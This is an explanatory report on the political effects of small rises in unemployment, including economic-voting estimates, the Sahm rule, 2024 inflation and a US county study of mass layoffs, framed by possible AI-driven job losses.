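# How Small Rises in Unemployment Affect Politics, and Whether AI Job Losses Could Do So Before Mass Unemployment

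## What is a small rise in unemployment, and what would count as political instability?

Unemployment can affect elections, protest, public opinion and, in the worst cases, the survival of a system of government. Political scientists and economists have studied these effects for decades, mostly in ordinary recessions and deep crises. In an ordinary recession, the unemployment rate rises by a few percentage points and falls again over some years. In a deep crisis, such as the one in Greece after 2008, a quarter of the workforce may be jobless. Artificial intelligence has renewed interest in the subject because workers may lose their jobs to it gradually, and some people expect that a rise of only two points would set off a backlash if voters blamed it on AI. Much of the disagreement comes from people meaning different things by "small" and "instability", so this section defines both terms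 first.

### The unemployment rate

The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force that has no job and is looking for one. The labour force is everyone who is either working or looking. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates the rate each month from a survey of about 60,000 households. According to Ballotpedia's *United States unemployment rate*, the Bureau counts jobless people as unemployed if they could start work and have actively searched for a job during the previous four weeks. Workers on temporary layoff who expect their employer to call them back also count.

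The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated in *The Employment Situation* (2026) that 163.6 million Americans had jobs and 6.9 million were unemployed in November 2026. That makes a labour force of 170.5 million and an unemployment rate of 4.0%.

Another 5.5 million people wanted a job in November but did not count as unemployed, because they had not looked in the past four weeks or were not available. They included 328,000 "discouraged" workers, who had stopped looking because they believed there were no jobs for them. Counting all 5.5 million as unemployed, and therefore as part of the labor force, would give a rate of about 7%. A further 4.5 million people counted as employed but worked part-time because they could not get full-time hours.

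The rate can therefore fall mainly because people leave the labour force. It went from 4.1% in October 2026 to 4.0% in November, as the number of unemployed people dropped by 200,000. But the number of people with jobs rose by only 22,000, and the labour force shrank by 178,000. Economists call this a fall for the wrong reason, as Rainey (2026) noted in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. A tenth of a point is also small enough to be survey noise, and the Bureau described the rate as little changed. The rate can also rise without anyone losing a job, when people who had stopped looking for work start again, as Marketplace explained in *How reliable is the Sahm Rule as a recession indicator* (2024).

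People who are never hired in the first place are even harder to see in unemployment figures. A graduate who cannot find the office job she trained for counts as unemployed if she applies every month, as employed if she takes café shifts, and as outside the labour force if she goes back to university and stops looking. Rudsari and Carradini report in *AI's effects on the US labor market in 2025* that many companies hired less for early-career roles that year, but they think it is unclear how much AI contributed to the rise in unemployment. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, told Fortune (2026) that she worried about such people because policymakers who watch only for layoffs and recessions may ignore them.

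### How many people is one point?

The US labour force is 170.5 million people, so a two-point rise in the unemployment rate would mean about 3.4 million more unemployed people in any given month. The number who would be unemployed at some point during the year is larger.

The monthly figure counts people who are unemployed at one time, so it is smaller than the number who are unemployed at some point in a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports in *Work Experience of the Population* (2026) that an average of 6.8 million people were unemployed each month in 2024, while 14.7 million were unemployed at some point in the year, or 8.3% of everyone who worked or looked for work. Of those 14.7 million, 12.1 million also held a job at some time in the year, and 2.6 million looked for work but did not work that year.

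What links the two numbers is how long people stay unemployed. An average stock of 6.8 million over 52 weeks is about 350 million weeks of unemployment. Spread over 14.7 million people, that comes to roughly 24 weeks each. (This is approximate, since the annual survey asks less detailed questions than the monthly one.) The same arithmetic applies to an extra point, which is about 89 million additional weeks a year:

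| If each extra person is out of work for | People affected in the year by a one-point rise |
|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 7.4 million |
| 24 weeks (about the 2024 average) | 3.7 million |
| 52 weeks | 1.7 million |

Two one-point rises in unemployment can be quite different. Layoffs followed by quick rehiring put many voters out of work briefly, while a hiring freeze keeps fewer people out of work for much longer. If political reactions depend on how many people have been unemployed, the layoffs should matter more. If they depend on how badly unemployment hurts people, the hiring freeze might. In either case, unemployment also affects the families of people without work. In 2025, 5.7% of American families had an unemployed member (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *5.7 percent of U.S. families included an unemployed person in 2025*, 2026).

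### Small rises and deep crises

In this report, a small rise in unemployment means an increase of one or two percentage points over a year or two. The United States recently had such a rise. Its unemployment rate was 3.4% in April 2023, according to Axios' *Why higher U.S. unemployment is a worry* (2023), and 4.5% in November 2025, before it came back down.

The rises in unemployment that people usually associate with political collapse were many times larger. The European figures below come from a comparison of the steepest rises of the previous forty years by economists at the Greek bank Eurobank (2014), and from *The European Trust Crisis and the Rise of Populism* (Algan, Guriev and colleagues, 2017), a study of how the 2008 crisis changed voting.

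| Place and years | Start | End | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023–2025 | 3.4% | 4.5% | 1.1 |
| European Union, 2007–2013 | 7% | 11% | 4 |
| Ireland, 1979–1986 | 7.8% | 16.8% | 9 |
| Finland, 1989–1994 | 3.1% | 16.6% | 13.5 |
| Spain, 1976–1987 | 4.9% | 18.5% | 13.6 |
| Greece, 2007–2013 | under 9% | over 27% | 19 |

A rise in unemployment as large as Greece's would put about 32 million more people out of work in today's United States, compared with 3.4 million for a two-point rise. Deep crises also last a long time. Of the three earlier cases in the table (Ireland, Finland and Spain), only Ireland had returned to its old rate, and not until 1998. We may therefore learn very little from Greece about a rise of one or two points.

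### Do small rises stay small?

In American history they mostly have not, and the best-known evidence is the Sahm rule. Sahm (2019), in *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, proposed that the government send people money automatically at the start of a recession, and she needed a trigger that would go off early and seldom by mistake. Her trigger compares the average unemployment rate over the latest three months with the lowest such average in the previous twelve:

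$$S_t = \bar{u}_t - \min(\bar{u}_{t-1}, \dots, \bar{u}_{t-12})$$

Here $\bar{u}_t$ is the three-month average in month $t$, which smooths out random jumps in the household survey. When $S_t$ reaches 0.5 points, a recession has probably begun. In October 2023, the average was 3.83% and the earlier low was 3.5%, so the indicator was 0.33 points, below the threshold. Sahm used the change in the rate rather than its level because the normal level of unemployment drifts over the decades.

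Early in each US recession from 1970 on, the unemployment rate rose by at least half a point, and on average the rule would have signaled a recession within three months of its start. In every recession since the mid-1970s, unemployment eventually rose by at least two points. The usual explanation for this growth is a feedback loop in which people who lose their jobs spend less, so businesses sell less and cut more workers (New England News Collaborative, 2023). The size of the early rise is a poor guide to how far unemployment will eventually rise. Unemployment went up by similar amounts at the start of the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions, but then rose more than twice as far in the second.

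The economist Scott Sumner had noticed a related pattern, as he recalled in *Sahm's Rule and mini-recessions*, a post on his blog, The Money Illusion. In US data since 1948, he found twelve occasions when unemployment rose by more than 0.6 points during an expansion. Eleven ended in recession, and the twelfth was the 1959 steel strike. The mildest recession, in 1980, raised the rate by 2.2 points, so almost no increases ended up between 0.6 and 2.2 points.

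One- or two-point rises fall in that gap, which makes their political effects hard to study. For most of the period since the war, the United States has almost never had a national rise that stopped at that size. So its national elections show how voters behave in recessions, when wages, house prices and savings often suffer as well. Researchers who want to study small rises have to look at states, counties and regions, or abroad.

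Sahm herself has said that the pattern is not a law. *Has the Recession Started?* (Michaillat and Saez, 2024) found that her rule made no errors between 1960 and 2022. But *Rising unemployment does not mean recession is inevitable*, Atkinson's analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, counted a false alarm in 1976 as well as the one in 1959, probably because he used the government's figures from before they were revised. The indicator works badly in Japan, according to *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026), and Sumner thinks other countries do have the "mini-recessions" that America lacks.

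The recent American rise is the clearest exception. Sahm's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*, which the St. Louis Fed publishes, reached 0.53 in July 2024. Sahm said at the time that the country was not in a recession, and none followed. Atkinson pointed out that layoffs had stayed low while output and household wealth kept growing, so slow hiring accounted for more of the rise than usual. He also noted that such gradual rises have been rare. By 3 December 2026 the indicator was back at zero, as EconoTimes reported in *US recession gauges show no signals as of Dec. 3* (2026). This is only one case, but it suggests that if employers use AI mainly to avoid hiring, unemployment could creep up in the same way, without the spiral. If they use it to lay people off in large numbers, the older pattern is the better guide, and a two-point rise might keep growing.

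### A ladder of political outcomes

"Political instability" can mean anything from a bad night for the governing party to a coup. It helps to separate five outcomes, running roughly from the most ordinary to the gravest:

1. Incumbents lose votes. The party or person in office does worse than it would have done with lower unemployment.
2. Radical parties gain. Votes move to the far left or far right, outside the parties that usually govern.
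3. Protest or violence grows. People strike, march, riot or attack political targets more often.
4. Demands for radical policy spread. Large numbers of people want measures that were on the fringe before. A backlash belongs here: negative feeling that has turned into concrete demands for punitive or restrictive policy, such as a ban on a technology.
5. The constitutional order itself comes under threat. Leaders ignore courts or election results, or groups try to take power by force.

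The term "political instability" fits best when there is sustained unrest or a threat to the constitution. A government losing an election is not instability in any useful sense, because elections exist to let voters remove governments. Radical parties and radical demands are political change, which may or may not lead to instability.

Evidence that rising unemployment causes one form of political instability does not show that it causes more serious forms. Algan and colleagues cite work by Matakos and Xefteris which found that mild recessions increase support for mainstream parties, while large downturns increase the anti-establishment vote. If that is right, a small rise in unemployment could cost a government its majority and benefit the established opposition without helping radical parties. In a VoxEU summary of their own study, Algan and colleagues also report that where unemployment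 rose, trust in national and European parliaments fell, but trust in the police did not.

Nor does a country have to climb in order. Mainstream parties can take up a radical demand before any radical party gains from it.

### Telling cause from coincidence

When a far-right party does well in an election after unemployment rises, unemployment may be the cause, but so may immigration, a scandal or a new party leader. Researchers have a few standard ways of narrowing down the cause, and the study by Algan and colleagues uses two of them.

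The first is the panel study, which follows the same places over time and compares each with its own past. Theirs covers more than 220 regions in 26 European countries between 2000 and 2017. In simplified form it fits the equation

$$V_{rt} = a_r + b_t + \beta U_{rt} + e_{rt}$$

where $V_{rt}$ is a party's vote share in region $r$ at time $t$ and $U_{rt}$ is unemployment there. The term $a_r$ absorbs whatever is permanent about the region, such as its geography or a long radical tradition. The term $b_t$ absorbs whatever moved all regions at once. What is left is $\beta$, the change in votes that goes with one more point of unemployment in a region, and $e_{rt}$, which is everything unexplained. For populist parties $\beta$ came out at about one point. It was the *change* in unemployment that went with these votes, and not its level, so a region used to 12% could be calmer than one that had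 just gone from 4% to 8%.

A panel cannot separate the effect of unemployment from that of something else that changed in the same region at the same time. To do that, researchers look for an instrument, an outside factor that moves unemployment but should affect votes in no other way. Algan and colleagues used the share of construction in each region's economy before the crisis, because regions that had built a lot lost more jobs when the property bubble burst. They predicted each region's rise in unemployment from its construction share, then compared the predicted rise with votes. Each additional percentage point of unemployment was associated with a gain of 2 to 4 percentage points for anti-establishment parties, a broader group than the populists. The estimate could be wrong if construction affected votes in some other way. For example, a building boom may also attract immigrants. The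 authors found that neither immigration nor education explained the result, but they concede that the construction share is not truly random. The estimate also describes people who lost work in a property crash, and other kinds of job loss may have different effects.

In a matched comparison, a researcher pairs each worker who lost a job when a factory closed with one of the same age, trade and past vote whose factory stayed open, then compares how the two vote afterwards. But workers who look alike on paper may differ in ways nobody recorded. Random assignment makes the groups more comparable. Sahm's chapter gives an example from outside politics. In 2001 and 2008 the US government sent out tax rebates in an order set by the last two digits of people's Social Security numbers, so economists could compare households that had the money with similar ones still waiting for it in the same weeks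 of a recession. Layoffs aren't assigned at random, so studies of unemployment have to rely on events such as factory closures and property crashes.

None of these methods prevents the mistake of inferring individual behaviour from regional averages. Suppose unemployment in a region rises from 5% to 10% and the radical vote from 10% to 15%. The new radical votes may have come from worried neighbours who still had jobs, while the newly unemployed stayed at home on election day. One point of unemployment is one percent of the *labour force*, which is less than one percent of adults. Even if every newly unemployed person had switched to an anti-establishment party, that would not account for the lower end of the estimate of 2 to 4 points. Unless far more people had been through unemployment than the monthly figure shows, a large part of the swing must have come from voters who kept their jobs.

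## How many votes does a government lose when unemployment rises by one point?

The most common political effect of rising unemployment is that the incumbent loses votes. Political scientists call this economic voting, meaning that people vote for or against the party in office according to how the economy is doing. Hundreds of studies have examined it, but estimates of the vote share a government loses when unemployment rises by one point range from zero to 2.3 points. Some researchers also doubt that the incumbent is always the loser, and think unemployment shifts votes to the left whoever is in office.

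### The range of estimates

Ray Fair, a Yale economist, made the best-known early estimate in 1978. He calculated from American presidential elections that a one-point rise in unemployment cost the party in the White House 2.3 points of the vote. A party heading for 51% would end up with 48.7%.

That is probably too high for a small rise today. Fair's data start in 1916, and Gordon (2024) pointed out in *How Do Electoral Votes, Presidential Approval, and Consumer Sentiment Respond to Economic Indicators?* that the huge swings of the 1930s weigh heavily in results from that period. Output fell at a record rate before the 1932 election and grew at a record rate before the 1936 election. An estimate that depends heavily on those two elections reflects the effects of deep crises more than those of a rise in unemployment from 4% to 5%.

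National rises in unemployment also tend to come with recessions, so a statistical model that includes unemployment but leaves out growth will attribute the effect of the whole recession to unemployment. Fair's later equations dropped unemployment and predict the vote from growth per person in the election year, the number of quarters of strong growth during the term, and inflation. After his equation badly missed the 1992 result, Fair (1996), in *The Effect of Economic Events on Votes for President*, concluded that voters look back further than he had thought. A rise in unemployment in the first half of a president's term may therefore still affect the vote at the end of it.

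Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, studied which economic indicators helped to predict electoral votes, the state-by-state votes that decide who becomes president, in the 17 elections from 1956 to 2020. After he accounted for the president's approval rating, growth and a measure of inflation over the whole term helped to predict the result, but unemployment did not. Unemployment still matters indirectly in his results because it lowers the approval rating, and in one of his simpler equations each point of approval adds about 8 electoral votes. He also cites work by Berlemann and colleagues, who found that a rise in unemployment hurts approval more than an equal fall helps it. With only 17 elections, and indicators that tend to move together, he could easily have missed a modest direct effect.

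The 1984 election is an example of growth outweighing unemployment. Unemployment averaged a high 7.4% over the year to mid-1984, yet Ronald Reagan won 525 of the 538 electoral votes. Output per person had grown by 6.8% over the same year, unemployment was falling quickly, and inflation was far lower than in the previous term.

A fair reading of the American evidence is that unemployment by itself has no direct effect on the government's vote. The 2.3-point estimate is closer to the combined effect of unemployment and the recession around it. The more recent estimates of about one point, from Western Europe and from American counties, measure how much the left gains rather than how much the government loses.

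### Has polarisation weakened the link?

Economic voting depends on people who are willing to change sides, and the United States has fewer of them than it used to. Ellis and Ura (2025), in *Partisan Polarization Mitigates Economic Voting in US Presidential Elections, 1952–2020*, found that the economy has less influence on the incumbent party's vote share when the parties are further apart. Their data cover only 18 elections, which is few for such a claim, but Robert Embree's comparison of states, described in ICPSR's *Political polarization weakens the link between the economy and voting*, also found that growth affects presidential votes less in more polarised states.

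A party's supporters can punish it for a bad economy by voting for the other side or by staying at home. Moreira (2025), in *Is It Still the Economy?*, used county results to check whether polarisation had simply led people to stay at home instead of switching sides, and found that both responses had become weaker. His surveys suggest one reason, which is that people who see the parties as further apart are less likely to admit that the economy is doing badly while their own party holds the presidency.

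Some voters still react. Schaffner and Soler (2025), in *Pocketbook Voting in a Polarized Era*, found in surveys from 2020 to 2024 that independents under financial strain turned strongly against the incumbent. People attached to a party mostly stayed loyal unless their hardship was severe.

The 2008 election gives some idea of how much the economy's effect on votes has weakened. Gordon's equation, which fits the landslides of earlier decades well, predicted that the Republican John McCain would win 60 electoral votes in the middle of a financial crisis. He won 173. Most of this research concerns growth or hardship in general, but it is fairly safe to assume that the effect of unemployment has weakened too. If so, estimates from the 1970s are too high for today's voters.

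### Does unemployment help the left?

Work on economic voting usually treats unemployment as a valence issue, one on which everybody wants the same thing and voters only judge how well the government has done. On a position issue, such as how heavily to tax the rich, voters want different things and pick the party closest to them. Unemployment may be partly a position issue, because some people would accept higher public spending to reduce it and others would not. Votes could then also depend on issue ownership, the belief that one party handles a problem better, whoever is in office. A party seen as better at handling unemployment could gain votes when unemployment rises, even while it governs.

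Wright (2012), in *Unemployment and the Democratic Electoral Advantage*, used county data on 175 midterm elections for governor and four presidential elections between 1994 and 2010 to test how unemployment affects the Democratic vote. Other things being equal, Democrats did better where unemployment was higher. They gained most when Republicans were in office, as ordinary economic voting would predict, but they also gained when they were in office themselves, when it would predict a loss.

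Other American work points the same way. A student thesis by McGrath (2016), *Do Democrats benefit from high unemployment…*, compared states over the presidential elections from 1980 to 2012. Higher unemployment helped Democrats under presidents of either party, while growth helped whichever party was in office. Even in 1980, when the Democrat Jimmy Carter lost badly in a recession, he did better in the states with more unemployment, according to research that Park and Reeves (2020) cite in *Local Unemployment and Voting for President*. (This is weak evidence taken alone, since old industrial states might have both more unemployment and more Democrats.)

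*From Pink Slips to Polling Stations* (Hernandez Martinez, Krolikowski and McCallum, 2026), a paper mainly about mass layoffs, gives the most recent figure. In elections from 1996 to 2024, one more point of county unemployment goes with a Democratic lead about 0.50 points wider, measured as a share of all citizens of voting age. Only about half of those citizens voted in the average election studied, so the lead widens by about one point of the votes cast, and the Democratic share rises by about half a point.

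Hernandez Martinez and colleagues compare counties in the same state that are voting for the same office in the same year, so their comparison can't detect anything that shifts all of those counties equally. If every voter in Ohio punished the president equally for the *national* unemployment rate, the comparison would show no effect. Unemployment could therefore hurt the incumbent nationally while helping Democrats in the counties where it is highest.

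Finding out which effect is larger requires nationwide results from more elections than the United States has held. *Economic Policy Voting and Incumbency* (Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck, 2013) uses 149 elections from 21 Western European cases between 1982 and 2012, counting West Germany and united Germany separately. Earlier studies of single countries had found different effects. Socialists in Spain and Hungary seemed to gain votes from rising unemployment even when in office, Belgian Socialists lost votes when in office, and in Norway the effect depended on whether the left was governing.

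Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck added up the votes of social democratic, socialist and communist parties and related them to the change in the unemployment rate since the start of the parliamentary term. On average the left gained 0.41 points of vote share for each point of unemployment. That average combined two opposite effects, which came apart when they took account of who was governing:

$$\text{left's gain per point of unemployment} = 0.97 - 1.46\,L$$

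Here $L$ is the left's share of the seats held by the governing parties. The left gains 0.97 points when it is entirely in opposition ($L = 0$) and loses 0.49 when it governs alone ($L = 1$). The effect is zero when the left holds about two-thirds of the government's seats. With six other statistical methods, the estimated loss for an all-left government was between 0.41 and 0.92 points. The type of welfare state made no difference. The left's vote responded to the change in unemployment but not to its *level*, and Algan and colleagues found the same for the populist vote in European regions.

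These figures allow a rough comparison of punishment and issue ownership. Suppose any government loses $p$ points to the other side for each point that unemployment rises, and the left always gains $b$ points because it owns the issue. Then $b + p = 0.97$ and $b - p = -0.49$, so $p$ is 0.73 and $b$ is 0.24, which makes punishment about three times as strong as ownership. This assumes that every vote a right-wing government loses goes to the left. That is too simple for countries with many parties, where some of the votes presumably go to the radical right.

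Park and Reeves looked for both effects in the same American voters. They linked large surveys from the 2008, 2012 and 2016 elections to unemployment in each person's county. They supposed that local unemployment might make people gloomier about the national economy, and so turn them against the president's party, or might push them towards the Democrats directly, because they trust Democrats to deal with unemployment. To separate the two, Park and Reeves estimated how a person would vote if local unemployment rose while her view of the national economy stayed the same, and how she would vote if only her view of the economy changed.

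Park and Reeves found that rising unemployment both hurts the president's party and helps Democrats. Under a Republican president, both effects reduce the incumbent party's vote, but under a Democratic president they offset each other, and the total can be positive, negative or close to zero. Park and Reeves think this is why so many earlier studies found little effect. One found that rising county unemployment added a tenth of a point to Barack Obama's vote in 2008, and another, covering 1988 to 2000, found that local unemployment mattered only in 1992.

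The direct effect is the weak point in Park and Reeves's argument. They did not measure issue ownership itself, because national surveys rarely ask which party would deal better with local job losses. Instead, they inferred it from the effect that remained after they accounted for people's views of the economy, and that remainder could have other causes. Still, the European and American results are reasonably consistent. In both, the left gets some benefit from owning the issue, and a rise in unemployment is a greater electoral risk for a right-wing government than for a left-wing one.

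### The 2024 election and the weight of inflation

In November 2024 the Democrats lost the White House even though American unemployment was low by historical standards. This looks like strong evidence against the idea that unemployment decides elections.

The 2024 US presidential election is much less of a problem for economic voting as a whole. Nearly all the academic models that rely on the economy predicted that Donald Trump would win the vote, according to Elections Etc's *Why was Trump elected again?* (2024). In Political Science Now's *2024 Post-Election Reflection Series*, Fair recalled forecasting 48.2% of the two-party vote for Kamala Harris two years before the election and 49.5% a week before it. Lewis-Beck and Tien (2024), in *The Political Economy Model*, predicted 48.1% using only President Biden's popularity and economic growth in the first half of the year. Harris got 49.19%,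 according to East Carolina University's *Dr. Lockerbie's 2024 Presidential Election Forecast*. Neither Fair nor Lewis-Beck and Tien used the unemployment rate.

Although unemployment was low, it rose during 2023 and 2024, as Hernandez Martinez and Panzitta (2026) discuss in *Immigration and the Unemployment Rate in 2023–2024*. By July 2024 it had risen by half a point, enough to trigger the Sahm rule. At Fair's old rate of 2.3 points of the vote per point of unemployment, that would have lost Harris about 1.2 points, more than the 0.8 points by which she fell short of half. But the estimate depends on the starting date, because over Biden's whole term unemployment fell a long way from its pandemic level, which should have helped her.

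Inflation explains the Democrats' loss in 2024 better than unemployment does. Voters do not seem to give a point of inflation the same weight as a point of unemployment, although the economist Arthur Okun's misery index simply adds the two rates together. Besides current inflation, Gordon used "excess inflation", the average rate over the latest 14 quarters minus the same average four years earlier. It was +2.8 points in mid-2024, and he estimates that it lost the Democrats 78 electoral votes.

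Gordon's results give no simple exchange rate, in which so many points of inflation cost as much as one point of unemployment, because unemployment has no separate weight in his equation for electoral votes. What they do allow is a comparison of inflation with whole recessions:

| Election | What hurt the incumbent party | Electoral votes lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Falling output | 108 |
| 2020 | Falling output | 86 |
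| 2024 | Excess inflation | 78 |
| 2008 | Falling output | 60 |

Nearly three points of extra inflation lost the Democrats about as many votes as a recession would have. The recession of 1980 raised unemployment by only 2.2 points, but the fall in output that came with it hurt Carter more than inflation hurt Harris. A two-point rise in unemployment that comes with a recession can therefore lose a party as many votes as a period of high inflation. Gordon's equation gives no reason to expect the same loss from a two-point rise without a recession, unless it lowers the president's approval rating.

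These figures are rough. The excess inflation estimate is only marginally significant, and Gordon's two best equations predicted 145 and 183 electoral votes for Harris, who won 226. In 2022–24, the main index of consumer sentiment was also 16 points lower than inflation could account for.

County data from 2024 point in the same direction but show a tiny effect. Patrick Flavin, a political scientist at Baylor University, estimated how much the cost of a family budget had risen in each county and compared this with the change in Trump's vote since 2020, holding the unemployment rate constant. *Donald Trump gained 2024 votes in areas where inflation was worse* (Petrova, 2026) reports that Trump gained 0.07 to 0.15 points more where inflation was one standard deviation higher. The link was stronger in poorer counties. This comparison also cannot show the effect of the price increase that all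 counties shared.

One likely reason for the difference is that inflation directly affects more people. Everyone who buys groceries notices it. A one-point rise in unemployment puts roughly 2% of the labour force out of work at some time in the year, and the rest hear about it from neighbours or the news.

### What it would mean in a close election

When an incumbent loses one point of the two-party vote, its margin falls by two points, because the opponent gains the point it lost. For example, a fall from 51% to 50% turns a two-point lead into a tie. The table applies three estimates of the loss in vote share to unemployment rises of one and two points. The first, zero, is the direct effect in Gordon's equation. The second, one point, is close to what the European left gains in opposition, and is used here as a typical loss for a government. The third is Fair's figure from 1978.

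| Share lost per point of unemployment | One-point rise: share | One-point rise: margin | Two-point rise: share | Two-point rise: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 9.2 |

Recent American presidential elections have been close enough for effects of this size to matter. Obama won 52.0% of the two-party vote in 2012, and Campbell, a political scientist at the University at Buffalo, counted only six closer presidential elections since 1900. Trump lost in 2020 with 47.7%.

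| Election | Winner's share of the two-party vote | Margin | Loss of share that would erase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 52.0% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 2020 | 52.3% | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 2024 | 50.8% | 1.6 | 0.8 |

If an incumbent loses one point of vote share for each point that unemployment rises, a one-point rise would wipe out a lead like the one in 2024, but not leads like those in 2012 and 2020. A two-point rise would wipe out the 2012 lead exactly and most of the 2020 one. At Fair's rate, even a one-point rise would wipe out any of the three. Polarisation means that fewer people change their vote, but it also makes elections closer, so fewer changed votes are needed to defeat the incumbent.

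The example leaves out some complications. The Democrats won the popular vote in 2000 and 2016 but lost the presidency, so the effect of job losses on an election depends heavily on which states they occur in. A supporter who stays at home reduces the incumbent's margin by one vote, while one who switches sides reduces it by two. In a country with many parties, the lost votes may be spread among several of them, leaving the largest governing party in first place.

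For a rise of one or two points without a recession, an estimated loss of zero to one point of vote share per point of unemployment seems defensible, with the higher end more likely for a Republican president. Fair's figure is better suited to rises that come with a recession. Even then, losing 2.3 points of the roughly 150 million votes cast for president in 2024 would mean about 3.5 million people changing sides, and as in the European regions, most of them would have to be people who kept their jobs.

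## What happens to the vote in a place that has just had a mass layoff?

A mass layoff happens at a named employer on a known date, so it is easier to compare how people voted before and after it than with a general rise in unemployment, which can have many causes and take many months. A paper by Hernandez Martinez and colleagues, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland in August 2026, made this comparison for counties across the United States. It found that a large layoff moves the local vote slightly towards the Democrats, apparently because fewer Republicans vote. Studies from Britain and Spain reach different conclusions about whether voters punish the government, and none of these local comparisons can measure a reaction shared by voters everywhere at once.

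### How the study compared counties

The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires American employers with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' written notice before a mass layoff. It applies when a site closes and at least 50 people lose their jobs, or when an employer lays off 500 people at one site, or 50 if they make up a third of the site's workforce. Hernandez Martinez and colleagues collected about 85,000 of these notices from 1990 to 2025 and linked them to county results for president, governor, Senate and House from 1996 to 2024. The data cover only five states in 1996 and 37 by 2016.

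Most notices are too small to matter to a whole county. To find the large ones, the researchers added up the workers covered by a county's notices over three months and divided by its labour force. They counted an event as sizable if this share was in the top 15%, which meant at least 0.6% of the labour force, and at least 50 workers were affected. They kept only events in counties that had had no other sizable event in the previous four years, which left 1,703 events in 1,300 counties.

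For each event, they then looked for up to four counties in the same state that had no sizable layoff but had similar turnout, Republican vote shares, unemployment, labour force size and earlier layoff notices. They found a match for 1,508 events. In the median matched event, 206 workers received notice, or 1.1% of the county's labour force, ten months before the next election. In simplified form, the effect of a layoff is

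$$\text{effect} = (V^{L}_{\text{after}} - V^{L}_{\text{before}}) - (V^{C}_{\text{after}} - V^{C}_{\text{before}})$$

where $V^{L}$ is the vote in the county with the layoff and $V^{C}$ is the average vote in its matched counties. The method assumes that the two would have moved in parallel without the layoff. They did so in the elections before it, which supports the assumption but can't prove it.

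The study counts votes per 100 citizens of voting age, whether or not they voted, so one party's total can fall without the other's rising. The effects below are averages over the next four election dates, which cover up to eight years.

| Per 100 citizens of voting age | Average before the layoff | Effect of the layoff |
|---|---|---|
| Republican votes | 29.4 | −0.32 |
| Democratic votes | 19.4 | +0.18 |
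| Democratic lead over Republicans | −10.0 | +0.50 |
| All votes (turnout) | 50.2 | −0.14 |

The fall in turnout is small enough to be due to chance. However, a version of the analysis that compared each office only with itself found a fall of 0.19 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

The change in the Democratic lead is about the same as the change associated with one more point of county unemployment. But the layoff effect does not seem to be simply the effect of higher unemployment. Hernandez Martinez and colleagues had already adjusted for the county's unemployment rate, and the estimate was still 0.50 when they dropped that adjustment and all the others. Private firms in the affected counties cut more jobs after the notices, but adjusting for those cuts reduced the estimate by only about 12%, so the announcement may matter in itself. The researchers are cautious about this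 because their measure covers job cuts at every private firm in the county, not only at those that gave notice.

The result holds up well under different assumptions. In 19 of 20 alternative versions of the analysis, the Democratic lead widened by between 0.40 and 0.73 points. The effect was similar whether the layoff came within a year of the election or one to two years before it, and whether or not the jobs were in manufacturing. Dropping comparison counties from the same local labour market also changed little, which suggests that the effect mostly stays inside the county.

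The exception was the version that matched counties on longer economic histories. In that version, the effect fell to 0.32 points, with hardly any Democratic gain, and was only marginally significant. Some of the half-point effect may therefore reflect a slow local decline that began before the layoff notice.

### What 300 votes can change

The average county in the study has about 60,000 citizens of voting age. At the average rates in the table, about 17,640 of them vote Republican and 11,640 vote Democratic, so the Republicans lead by about 6,000 votes. After a sizable layoff, the Republicans lose about 190 votes and the Democrats gain about 110, which cuts the Republican lead to about 5,700.

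A shift of that size seldom changes a result. The gap between the parties at the next election, measured as a share of citizens, was under half a percentage point in only about 2% of the cases studied. Hernandez Martinez and colleagues found no clear change in Democrats' chances of coming first in the county or winning the House district. They also found no clear evidence that Democrats won statewide races more often where more workers had received notice.

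The House test is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. It covers only 298 district elections, and its two estimates of the change in the chance of a Democratic win were −1.5 and +0.1 percentage points, each with a standard error above 2.5 points. A few hundred votes could still matter in a very close state, but a layoff in one county is unlikely to decide the result.

Incumbents did not clearly lose votes either. The vote share of incumbent candidates fell by 0.18 points, which is within the range of chance, and the incumbent party's share barely changed. One reason may be that the test pools incumbents of both parties. If layoffs help Democrats, they help Democratic incumbents and hurt Republican ones, so the average effect can be near zero even though votes have shifted. The data on House incumbents are also limited because the researchers could identify the incumbent party's votes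 in only 14% of cases.

### Staying at home or switching sides?

Hernandez Martinez and colleagues used the Cooperative Election Study to find out whether Republicans stayed at home or switched sides, which county totals cannot show. In this large survey, Americans report how they plan to vote and later how they voted. The survey's researchers also check official records to see whether respondents voted.

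People in counties with a layoff were no more likely than others to plan to vote for one major party and then vote for the other. But after a layoff, turnout among people who leaned Republican fell by 4.2 points relative to turnout among people who leaned Democratic. Among those who had said they intended to vote, the relative fall was 5.1 points.

This is the weakest part of the study. Both survey gaps are significant only at the 10% level, and they are larger than the election returns imply. In the returns, Republicans lost about 1% of their voters and Democrats gained about 1%. With half of citizens voting, that is a turnout gap of roughly one point, about a quarter of the survey's estimate. The survey's margin of error includes one point, so the two sources are compatible, but the survey is better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size.

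The researchers suggest that a layoff makes people worry about economic protection, an issue that voters associate with Democrats. This would give Democratic supporters an extra reason to vote, while some Republicans would feel torn between the worry and their party and not vote. This is one interpretation, which the researchers did not test. They did check two simpler explanations, that people had moved away and that presidential candidates had visited the affected counties more, and neither accounted for the result.

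### Do voters punish the government?

British evidence gives even less support to the idea that voters punish incumbents for layoffs. *Do mass layoffs affect voting behaviour?* (Braakmann and Vermeulen, 2023) used media reports of layoffs to compare parliamentary constituencies in the general elections of 2010, 2015, 2017 and 2019. It found no evidence that layoff announcements hurt the sitting member of parliament or the party in government. It also found no effect on people's stated party preferences, so tactical voting did not explain the result.

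Britain showed no sign of the American pattern. A Conservative prime minister was in office at three of those four elections, so a shift to the left after layoffs should have reduced the government's vote. The layoffs were about as large as the American ones, so size does not explain the difference. Braakmann and Vermeulen also found that layoffs barely changed what people expected of the economy, which may be why the layoffs did not change votes.

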